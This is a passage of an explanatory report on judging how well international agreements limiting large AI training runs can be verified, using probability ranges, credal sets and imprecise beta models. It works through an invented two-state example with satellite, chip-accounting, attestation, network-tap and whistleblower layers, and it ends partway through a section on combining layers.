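# Using probability ranges and sensitivity analysis to judge how well an AI agreement can be verified

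## What a detection estimate claims, and why a single figure may not be justified

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep its rules. Arms control has relied on satellites, inspectors and seismographs for this, and researchers have proposed counterparts for agreements on artificial intelligence. No government can see everything a rival does, so the parties want an estimate of how likely a violation is to be detected. This detection estimate is usually a probability. For AI agreements, the evidence behind such estimates is thin, because most of the proposed methods have never been tested against a determined violator. Where the evidence does not support a single probability, the theory of imprecise probability allows the analyst to report a range or a set of probabilities instead.

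### What an agreement might limit, and how a party might cheat

Most proposals concern the largest AI systems. Developing one takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, in data centers whose buildings and power supplies are visible from outside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a demanding case in which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible rules, including regular tests of new models for dangerous capabilities and limits on models specialized for military purposes. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules on frontier development can be designed so that outsiders can verify and audit them.

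In an invented agreement, two states, Arden and Boral, promise to declare every large data center on their territory and every large training run in those data centers. Boral worries that Arden will carry out an undeclared run on 10,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia.

Arden has two basic evasion routes. It could build a hidden data center and fill it with chips that Boral does not know about, or it could use a declared data center and conceal the run or describe it falsely. An evader will tend to prefer the route with the lower chance of detection, though Baker and colleagues point out that small violations on several routes could add up to a large one.

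### The layers

A verification layer is one way to detect violations, and it can fail separately from the other layers. An agreement's regime consists of all its layers and the rules for using them. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, which they consider largely independent.

| Layer | How it would work | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that one side may not trust |
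| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work accounts for all the computation | Unsolved technical problems; the analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially and have incentives to do so | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
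| Interviews of personnel | Interviewers look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues use "layer" more narrowly than it is used above. Each of their layers has to cover every evasion route, so they class satellite imagery as a supplement. In the wider sense, satellite imagery and chip accounting (tracking chips from factory to data center) are both layers.

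Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one of the six layers could verify compliance on its own. But many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and they expect that evaders could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research advances substantially. The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but their effectiveness is unclear. Their view that the layers are independent is also a judgment, based on the literature, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews; there is no record of performance to draw on. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues) still found that mechanisms varied in maturity and needed further research and testing.

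### What the probability is a probability of

Detection probability is the chance that a stated violation, if a party attempts it, comes to light within a stated time. If T is the time from the start of the violation to its detection, the quantity is

P(T ≤ t | kind, size, effort, regime).

The vertical bar means "given". For the invented agreement, one such quantity is the chance that Boral detects Arden's run within 12 months, given that the run takes place in a hidden data center, uses 10,000 H100-equivalents and is concealed with the full resources of a state. If an estimate omits any of these conditions, two analysts can report different figures without disagreeing.

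Each condition can change the detection probability a lot. Baker and colleagues expect analog sensors to miss small deployments, because these would fall within the instruments' margin of error. Effort matters at least as much, since a company that cuts corners is much easier to catch than a government that screens its staff and can punish whistleblowers. The time limit matters because late detection may be useless, and Daley asks whether detection would come soon enough to act on. The regime's rules matter too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that checks on a whole data center's power draw would not work if power-hungry tasks unrelated to AI ran in the same building. A rule that keeps AI chips in separate buildings therefore raises the detection probability of a layer without any change to the instruments.

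An analyst also has to decide what counts as detection. A guilty party may refuse an inspection, so that nobody sees the violation itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define such a refusal as a procedural violation. The detection probability would then be higher, because it would include refusals as well as observed violations.

Detection probability is the chance that a regime catches a violation if one occurs. It is easily confused with the chance that a party is honest if no alarm is raised, which also depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand. Suppose a regime has a 0.9 probability of detecting a particular violation within a stated period and never raises a false alarm, and the period passes without one. An observer who initially put the chance of cheating at 20 percent should now put it at about 2.4 percent, while one who started at 50 percent should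 put it at about 9 percent, even though both accept the same detection probability.

The probability also doesn't determine how much detection is enough. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers came from political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not from seismologists.

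### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose one of the 100 racks of chips in a declared hall contains a violation, and an inspector opens 50 racks at random. The chance of finding the bad rack is exactly 0.5. This uncertainty comes from chance variation, so statisticians call it aleatory, and anyone who knows the procedure can work out the figure.

Now suppose the agreement relies on hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographic report of what it is running. Nobody knows whether a capable state could tamper with the hardware and forge the report. If it could, the probability that attestation detects a violation would be 0, and otherwise it would be 1. An analyst with no evidence either way might also write down 0.5. The figure reflects a lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, and no procedure produced it.

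The difference determines whether repeating a check is useful. If the inspector makes three visits and draws a fresh random sample each time, the chance of finding the bad rack rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. Three rounds of attestation leave the other figure at 0.5, because an evader who can forge one report can forge them all. Only research into the hardware, such as a serious attempt to break it, would help. A reader who sees only "0.5" cannot tell which case applies and may spend money on repeat checks that add nothing.

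The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes the same point with coins. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses has good reason to give heads a probability of about 0.5. Someone who has seen no tosses of a coin of unknown bias may also settle on 0.5, since nothing favors either side. The balance of evidence is the same in both cases, but the weight of evidence is very different, and a single number records only the balance. With ranges, heads gets 0.5 for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

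The same probability can reflect different states of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives an example from Gärdenfors and Sahlin about three tennis matches. In the first, you know the players are evenly matched. In the second, you have never heard of either player. In the third, you have heard that one player is far better, but not which one. You might give each player a 0.5 chance of winning in all three matches. The attestation problem resembles the third match, because the true chance is probably close to 0 or close to 1, and 0.5 is about the least likely value.

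Analysts face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. Untested layers often involve this kind of uncertainty. For example, two engineers may disagree about both how likely an attack on a chip is to succeed and which attacks to consider.

### Ranges, credal sets and p-boxes

The simplest alternative to a single figure is a probability range: a lower and an upper bound, with no claim about which value between them is likelier. Take an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The chance of drawing red is 1/3. The chance of drawing blue lies somewhere from 0 to 2/3, and the midpoint of that range has no special standing. (For a verification layer the bounds are much harder to come by than for an urn, and each needs reasons of its own.)

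A credal set is the set of all probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out. It holds more information than a separate range for each outcome. In the urn, blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, but the two must add up to 2/3, and separate ranges omit that constraint. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives an example in which someone tosses a coin twice. Heads and tails are equally likely on each toss, but the second result may depend on the first in any way. The credal set includes the case where the tosses always match, the case where they never do, and every mixture of the two. The chance of at least one head is 1/2 if the tosses always match and 1 if they never do, so it ranges from 1/2 to 1. The same set describes a verification regime with two layers that each catch half of all violations, when nobody knows whether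 the layers fail together.

A probability box, or p-box, serves a similar purpose for a quantity such as the number of hidden chips or the months until detection. A quantity's cumulative distribution gives, for each value, the chance that the quantity is no greater than that value. When the evidence does not fix this curve, a p-box bounds it with one curve below and one above. In Walley's example, the p-box for the number of heads puts the chance of no heads between 0 and 1/2, the chance of at most one head between 1/2 and 1, and the chance of at most two at 1.

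A p-box is easier to draw than a credal set, but it can be looser. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, notes that it may admit distributions that no member of the credal set produces. In the coin example, two fair tosses give one head on average, however the tosses are linked, but from the p-box alone we could conclude only that the average lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

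### Where the idea comes from

Economists have doubted since at least 1921 that every probability can be given a number. That year, John Maynard Keynes argued that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, let alone given numerical values, and Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty.

The best-known test of the distinction is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example of the urn of 90 marbles. When people can bet on drawing red or blue for the same prize, many choose red. When they can bet on "not blue" or "not red", many choose "not red", which they know wins on exactly 60 marbles. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because preferring red to blue implies that red is more likely than blue, while preferring "not red" to "not blue" implies the opposite. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can still make both choices without being confused. According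 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some later experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than its fame implies.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, writing from the 1970s on, introduced the term "credal set". He argued that refusing to name one probability can reflect a clear judgment that the evidence would make any single number arbitrary, rather than confusion. Others think a careful reasoner should always settle on one distribution, and the dispute continues.

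Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave the field its name and much of its mathematics. It also interpreted the two bounds as betting prices, as the formal part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains. For a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, your lower probability is the most you would pay, and your upper probability is the least you would sell it for. Earlier theory, following Bruno de Finetti, assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at a price must be happy to sell at it, which makes the two prices equal. Walley dropped that assumption, so a cautious person might pay nothing for a ticket on blue and sell it only for 67 cents or more. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* compares this gap to the bid-ask spread on a stock market. The prices are consistent with one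 another exactly when the buying prices are the lowest expected values across some set of probability distributions, which connects the betting interpretation to credal sets.

The tickets are a blunt test of a detection estimate. Anyone who reports 0.5 for catching Arden's hidden data center should be willing to buy the ticket at 49 cents and sell it at 51. An analyst who would refuse both trades does not have a single probability to report. One good reason to refuse is that whoever offers the bet may know something the analyst does not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, two critics of the usual reading of Ellsberg's results, suggest that this suspicion is why people shun unknown odds. They meant this as an explanation that needs no imprecise probabilities, but in verification the suspicion is often correct. Arden can test in private whether it can forge an attestation report, then decide whether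 to cheat.

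## Giving each layer a defensible range

Boral's analysts cannot see the results of Arden's private tests, but they must estimate a probability range for each layer before they can judge the regime. Each end of a range needs its own reason that a skeptical colleague could check.

### Setting the bounds

The same steps work for every layer.

1. Fix the violation: its kind, its size, the time limit, the evader's effort and what will count as detection.
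2. List the evidence, and write next to each item what it measured. A test on ordinary buildings and a test on deliberately hidden ones belong on separate lines.
3. Argue for the lower bound. Assume that the evader is competent and that the untested parts of the layer fail, then ask what might still give the violation away.
4. Argue for the upper bound. Assume that the layer works as designed, then ask how a violation could still get past it.
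5. Record what would move each bound, and in which direction.

The upper and lower bounds of a layer's range are easier to defend when each has its own argument. Adding a margin to either side of a best guess is quicker, but any error in the guess then affects both bounds. Ranges built from separate arguments are often lopsided, because evidence that a layer can work is of little use in estimating how badly it can fail.

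You can check a lower bound with the betting tickets from the previous section. If your lower bound is 0.4 but you would not pay 40 cents for a ticket on detection from a seller who may know Arden's plans, the bound is too high.

Each range should describe one layer on its own. If a satellite image leads inspectors to a building and they confirm what is inside, the analyst can credit the detection to the satellites or to the inspectors, but has to apply that choice consistently. Otherwise the same success will count twice when the layers are combined.

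### From trials to a range

Some layers will have a test record. Suppose that a layer has faced n trial violations and detected k of them. A standard Bayesian analysis starts with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for an unknown proportion. Two numbers describe the starting curve: t, the detection probability that the analyst expects before seeing any trials, and s, the number of trials that this expectation is worth. After the trials, the probability of detecting the next violation is

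(k + s·t) / (n + s).

The trouble is t. For an untested layer nobody can defend a particular value, and when n is small the choice matters a great deal. Walley's solution was to fix s and let t take every value between 0 and 1. Setting t to 0 gives the lowest answer and setting it to 1 gives the highest, so the range is

k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

This is the imprecise beta model. The imprecise Dirichlet model extends it to more than two outcomes, such as "detected in time", "detected too late" and "missed".

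The same structure appears in work on power grids, where analysts have few blackouts to learn from. In *Robust estimation of risks from small samples*, Tindemans and Strbac (2013) start from a p-box that rules nothing out and average it with the observed data, giving the p-box a weight of s/(n + s) and the data a weight of n/(n + s). For a yes-or-no outcome, this average is exactly Walley's range.

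With s = 2, the model amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record. Counting both as misses gives the lower bound, and counting both as detections gives the upper bound.

| Detections | Trials | Range with s = 2 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 to 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 90 | 100 | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.02 |

The width is s/(n + s) whatever the results, so an agency can calculate how much a test program will narrow the range before running it. With s = 2, a width of 0.1 requires 18 trials.

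Analysts usually set s to 1 or 2. For 9 detections in 10 trials, s = 1 gives 0.82 to 0.91, which is narrower than the range in the table. One argument for s = 2 is that its range contains the answers from the usual "uninformative" starting curves, which are 0.83 and 0.86 for the same record. The analyst has to fix s in advance. If s could be any number, some starting opinions would be strong enough to outweigh any amount of data, and the range would stay at 0 to 1.

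### When the trials do not resemble the evader

The formula treats the real violation as one more trial of the same kind, which is the assumption most likely to fail in verification. A test team may have a few months and a modest budget, while Arden has years, a national budget and the power to punish anyone who talks.

Arden can also choose how to violate the agreement. Suppose a layer detected nine of ten trial violations. If the miss was bad luck, 0.75 to 0.92 is a fair range for the detection probability. If the team that evaded detection found a weakness that any competent state could find again, Arden will use that method, and the probability could be close to 0. The analyst therefore needs to know why the layer missed that violation.

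The analyst can allow for this by estimating how relevant the trials are. Let r be the lowest defensible probability that the real attempt resembles the trials. If it does not, the analyst assumes nothing about the outcome, so the lower bound falls from 0.75 to 0.75r and the upper bound rises from 0.92 to 0.92r + (1 − r). With r = 0.6, the range is 0.45 to 0.95. An evader with more resources than the test team should be at least as hard to catch, so in that case the analyst can reasonably leave the upper bound at 0.92 and change only the lower one.

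More trials of the same kind barely help at this point. If the same test team ran 1,000 trials and the layer detected 900, the model's estimate would be almost exactly 0.90, but with r = 0.6 the lower bound would be only 0.54. A better test team, which raises r, would help more than the extra 990 trials.

### Satellite imagery

Remote sensing has some test results. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier recognized every facility in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts (MW) and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

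For the small facilities, the imprecise beta model gives a range of 0 to 0.33. The result for the large ones is harder to use because Koopmanschap and Barten report a rate of 100 percent without the count. The upper bound is 1 for any perfect record, but the lower bound depends on the sample size. It would be 0.71 for five facilities and 0.91 for twenty. An analyst should get the count from Clymer's data before using this result.

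Cooling is an independent reason to expect a threshold near 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, nearly all of which turns into heat. A facility of that size typically sheds the heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet it fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits inside a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

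Arden's run is right at this threshold. Much of the published work concerns larger facilities, and test results from much larger ones may not apply to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and notes that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city sites and lack a clear visual signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that data centers may be hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings in satellite images, which are also unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI. Infrared images could help, because a data center in constant use may stay at a steady temperature all day.

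Detecting a violation also takes more than recognizing a data center in an image. Someone has to obtain a timely image of the right place, notice that the building is missing from Arden's declarations and establish what it is for. Epoch AI, a research group that maps American data centers from public sources, has found the first step difficult even where nobody is hiding anything. The group says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases.

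Epoch AI's catalog covers facilities that hold about 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Using 0.15 as a detection probability would be a mistake, because Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities and had no access to classified intelligence.

None of this evidence measures performance against a state that is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say their estimates assume no deliberate concealment. They think that, with concealment, nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. They also say concealment is under-investigated.

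Concealment makes detection less likely, but its main effect is to widen the range. A serious effort could remove most of what a satellite would look for, so the lower bound falls a long way. The upper bound falls only a little, because concealment could also fail or leave new traces, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not show.

### The 6 percent auditing error

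The most specific recent figure for declared data centers comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026), which proposes slowing AI development by limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Each company would log and classify every job run on its chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under significant adversarial pressure.

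The 6 percent estimate is for a system that does not exist yet, so there are no trials to put into the imprecise beta model. When Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted the proposal a day later, they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

The 6 percent figure describes how far a company's reported use of computing power might be from the truth, so subtracting it from 1 does not give a detection probability of 0.94. If the error is a share of all the audited computing power, how much it could hide depends on the size of the fleet. In a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents, 6 percent is 6,000, too few for a run like Arden's. In a fleet of 500,000, it is 30,000, enough for three such runs at once. The error becomes large enough to hide one such run when the fleet reaches about 167,000.

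Several assumptions have to hold before the figure is any use to Boral.

- The logs must cover all the relevant chips. Dean and Larsen list the use of outside computing power among the attacks that worry them most. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also warns that a company could do prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.
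- The auditor must be able to tell prohibited work from permitted work. Dean and Larsen find it hard to give a crisp definition of research that makes AI more capable, and they name misclassification as another of the most worrying attacks.
- Misreporting must be costly. They want the reports to carry legal liability, for example as part of a company's financial disclosures. Even then, they expect some risk of deception by executives and of conspiracies that the leadership does not know about.

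The last assumption is the hardest to carry over to an agreement between states. A company that lies to its auditor may be taken to court, but if Arden's government ordered the lie, Arden's courts would be unlikely to punish the company. The 6 percent suggests what a thorough audit might achieve, so an analyst could still use it as a reason for optimism about the upper bound, but it gives almost no support to a lower bound.

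### Common errors

Many published intervals are confidence intervals, not firm bounds. A 90 percent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value nine times out of ten. If an analyst treats five independent 90 percent intervals as firm bounds, the chance that all five contain their true values is only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.

This mistake is easy to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70 percent confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 facilities above 0.1 MW. They infer that the number above 1 MW must be between about 1,325 and 30,000. But if there are only 335 data centers above 10 MW, there could be fewer than 1,325 above 1 MW. The safe lower bound is 335, and it comes from a range that itself has only 70 percent confidence.

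Confidence intervals can also fail badly on small samples. The textbook formula puts a margin around the observed rate, based on the variation in the data. Clymer's classifier missed all four small facilities, so the data do not vary and the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, even though four misses cannot prove that detection is impossible. Tindemans and Strbac warn against this kind of interval for small samples. They find a related weakness in the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data. It cannot produce an outcome that is missing from the sample, so resampling four misses always gives four misses.

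For nine detections in ten trials, an exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.555 to 0.997, much wider than the imprecise beta model's range of 0.75 to 0.92. The confidence interval is wider because it estimates the long-run detection rate, which ten trials leave very uncertain, while the imprecise beta range is for the probability of detecting the next attempt, averaged over that uncertainty. Anyone reporting a range should state which kind it is. Neither allows for an evader who differs from the test team.

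Another error is to set ranges by habit. If every layer in a report has a range of "best guess plus or minus 0.2", the widths probably came from a template. For attestation, this would turn a guess of 0.5 into a range of 0.3 to 0.7. As the previous section explained, the true probability is likely to be near 0 or near 1, so this range would look cautious but exclude the most likely values.

A range of 0 to 1 is the right starting point for a device that nobody has built or studied, but for most layers, some evidence rules out part of it. An analyst who is afraid of being wrong may still give every layer a range of 0 to 1. No result could contradict that range, so readers learn nothing from it. If an analyst can't do better than 0 to 1, the report should call the layer unproven and name the test that would narrow the range.

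### The ranges for Arden and Boral

The table gives the ranges for the invented agreement, assuming a run on 10,000 H100-equivalents, a limit of 12 months and an evader with the full resources of a state. The figures are also invented. The evidence above makes them plausible but does not fix their exact values, so nobody should quote them as estimates for a real regime.

| Evasion route | Layer | Range | What would move it |
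|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data center | Remote sensing | 0.2 to 0.9 | Blind tests against deliberately concealed buildings |
| Hidden data center | Chip accounting | 0.3 to 0.8 | A verified count of chips made before the agreement |
| Hidden data center | Human sources | 0.1 to 0.6 | Evidence on how often staff of secret projects come forward |
| Misuse of a declared site | On-chip attestation | 0.1 to 0.95 | A serious, well-funded attempt to forge reports |
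| Misuse of a declared site | Network taps with recomputation | 0.5 to 0.95 | More attempts to get around the taps by independent teams |
| Misuse of a declared site | Human sources | 0.1 to 0.6 | The same evidence as for a hidden data center |

For remote sensing, Boral's analysts set the lower bound at 0.2 by multiplying two probabilities they are willing to defend. The first is a probability of at least 0.8 of finding a facility of this size if Arden does not hide it, and the second is a probability of at least 0.25 that Arden's concealment fails. The 0.25 is a judgment with little evidence behind it, and writing it down separately lets a colleague challenge it. The upper bound is 0.9 because satellites could simply miss the facility, which is close to the size at which the cooling equipment stops being distinctive.

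Chip accounting is easier because the industry is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory onward. The upper bound is only 0.8 because chips made before the agreement mostly enter the accounts through Arden's own declarations. The lower bound is 0.3 because 10,000 chips would be a small part of the worldwide stock with no known owner, which may be about a million. Chips that report their own location would not solve this problem yet because, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent false reports.

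For attestation, the range runs from 0.1 if Arden can forge the reports to 0.95 if it cannot. The lower bound is above zero only because there could be a slip somewhere among thousands of chips, and the upper bound is slightly below 1 because there could be errors in handling the reports.

Network taps would record the traffic between a data center and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data-carrying wire to compute a hash of what passes through, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later ask for the original data behind any hash and send it to a secure facility for checks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related system that repeats computations, cross-checks the results and physically monitors the equipment, so that neither side has to trust the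 other's digital devices.

Sampling sets the upper bound for this layer. If 2 percent of Arden's records are false and auditors recompute 150 records chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one false record is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 0.95. This uncertainty comes from chance, so Boral could raise the figure by paying for more checks.

The lower bound of 0.5 depends on another invented fact. Before signing, Boral had two teams of its own specialists try to hide a run behind a prototype, using any method they chose, and the system detected both attempts. Two detections in two trials give a range of 0.5 to 1 in the imprecise beta model, and the sampling limit lowers the upper bound to 0.95. The 0.5 also assumes that Arden's specialists are no better than Boral's. If Boral's analysts would defend only a 0.6 probability that the trials resemble the real attempt, the lower bound would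 drop to 0.3.

A real analyst would have even less evidence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the system overview, presents its assumptions about physical security as assertions based on the author's research and conversations with experts. It also calls for tests to identify what typically causes false alarms. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still considered the technical tools for verification unready for deployment in the December 2026 survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*.

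Human sources depend least on hardware. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could work even if a state split its AI development among many small sites, because a very dispersed network would probably need many accomplices. Arden's run would occupy only one site, so fewer people would need to know about it. The lower bound of 0.1 reflects a small, carefully screened staff, and the upper bound of 0.6 reflects the chance that at least one person talks or that an intelligence agency already has a source inside.

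The example uses the same range for human sources on both routes because Boral's analysts had no evidence to justify different ones. This is a simplification, since a hidden data center needs builders and suppliers as well as engineers, while a declared one has many employees who might notice something odd.

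## Combining layers and evasion routes into one range

Arden's hidden data center stays secret only if all three layers on that route miss it. The chance of that depends on how likely each layer is to miss and whether the layers tend to miss together. Boral's analysts have a probability range for each layer but almost no evidence about how the failures are related. They therefore repeat the calculation under several assumptions about that relationship, first for each evasion route and then for the whole regime.

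### Independent layers

Two layers are independent if learning that one has missed a violation would not change the probability that the other misses it. Suppose layer i detects the violation with probability pᵢ, so it misses with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the layers are independent, the chance that all n of them miss is the product of the individual chances. In every other case the violation comes to light, so the detection probability for the route is

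P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

At the midpoints of their ranges, the three layers that could reveal a hidden data center have detection probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35. The chance that all three miss is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.65, about 0.13, which leaves a detection probability of 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.92 for misuse of a declared site.

Using the full ranges takes no more work. Improving one layer shrinks its factor in the product and leaves the others unchanged, so P can only rise. P is therefore lowest when every layer is at its lower bound and highest when every layer is at its upper bound, and the analyst can ignore the combinations in between.

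| Evasion route | Every layer at its lower bound | Every layer at its midpoint | Every layer at its upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data center | 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.99 |
| Misuse of a declared site | 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60 | 0.92 | 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.00 |

The last figure is 0.999 before rounding, so detection is not quite certain even then.

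The midpoint result of 0.87 is much closer to the top of its range than to the bottom. This is because the layers' miss probabilities are multiplied together, so one good layer is enough to make the product small, and middling values for three layers combine into a high detection probability for the route. An analyst who used only midpoints would miss that the same evidence allows a detection probability of 0.50.

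The shortcut fails if improving one layer makes another worse. If Boral paid for more satellites by cutting the budget for human sources, the two layers could not both be at their upper bounds, and the analysts would have to search for the best combination within Boral's budget.

Assuming that layers are independent makes the combined probability of detection much higher than that of any single weak layer. Ten independent layers that each detect a violation with probability 0.1 would together detect it with probability 0.65. If all ten depended on the same clue, the combined probability would still be 0.1. Someone could therefore make a regime look stronger by splitting one layer into several on paper and treating them as independent.

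### An experiment on independence

The best-known test of this assumption comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method resembles a verification regime in that a failure of one part should not matter if the others work. Its supporters assumed that programs written separately would fail independently, and Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

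Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple antimissile system that had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

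Six of the programs never failed, and the other 21 were each right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students' shared teachers do not explain the result, because one Virginia program failed on 71 inputs and two of the Irvine programs each failed on all 71 as well. The programmers were all solving the same problem, and parts of it were hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake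 made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

The same thing can happen in verification if some violations are hard for every layer to detect. Suppose half of all violations are careless and half are careful. Each of two layers detects a careless violation with probability 0.9 and a careful one with probability 0.1, so each has an overall detection probability of 0.5. Together, the layers detect a careless violation with probability 0.99 and a careful one with probability 0.19, which averages to 0.59. The formula for independent layers would give 0.75. The layers' failures are related only because the same violations are hard for both, not because one layer interferes with the other.

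This is another reason to fix the kind, size and effort of a violation before estimating anything. Doing so removes the dependence that comes from mixing easy cases with hard ones, but some dependence remains because of what Boral cannot see, such as whether Arden has an especially good plan.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one problem, with programs of between 327 and 1,004 lines, and did not know whether other software would behave the same way. Supporters of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. They added that a group led by NASA had since run 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs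 and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later built a formal model of the joint failures and concluded that minor changes in the programmers' working environment would probably do little to prevent them.

Redundancy still helped in the 1986 experiment. Single programs failed on average 0.07 percent of the time and groups of three failed 0.004 percent of the time, about a seventeenfold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on roughly one input in a million, an improvement of several hundredfold. The seventeenfold figure does not carry over to verification, because the groups needed a majority of programs to be right, while verification needs only one of three layers to work.

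The analogy is also closer for some layers than for others. Attestation and network taps both rely on digital devices that the same kind of specialist would attack, whereas a satellite and a whistleblower have very little in common. The experiment is a good reason not to assume independence, but it cannot show how strongly Boral's layers are linked. Direct evidence would be hard to get. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence between programs at very high levels of reliability. Verification layers need not be nearly as reliable as flight software, but most of them have no test record, either individually or in combination.

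### Unknown dependence

If Boral's analysts cannot defend independence, they can calculate a range that assumes nothing about how the layers' failures are related. At least one layer detects the violation whenever the best layer does, so P cannot be lower than the highest of the individual probabilities. Nor can P be higher than their sum, because adding the probabilities counts a violation twice if two layers both detect it. Since no probability exceeds 1,

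max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

These are the Fréchet bounds. Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in the 1930s, and George Boole had worked with similar limits in 1854.

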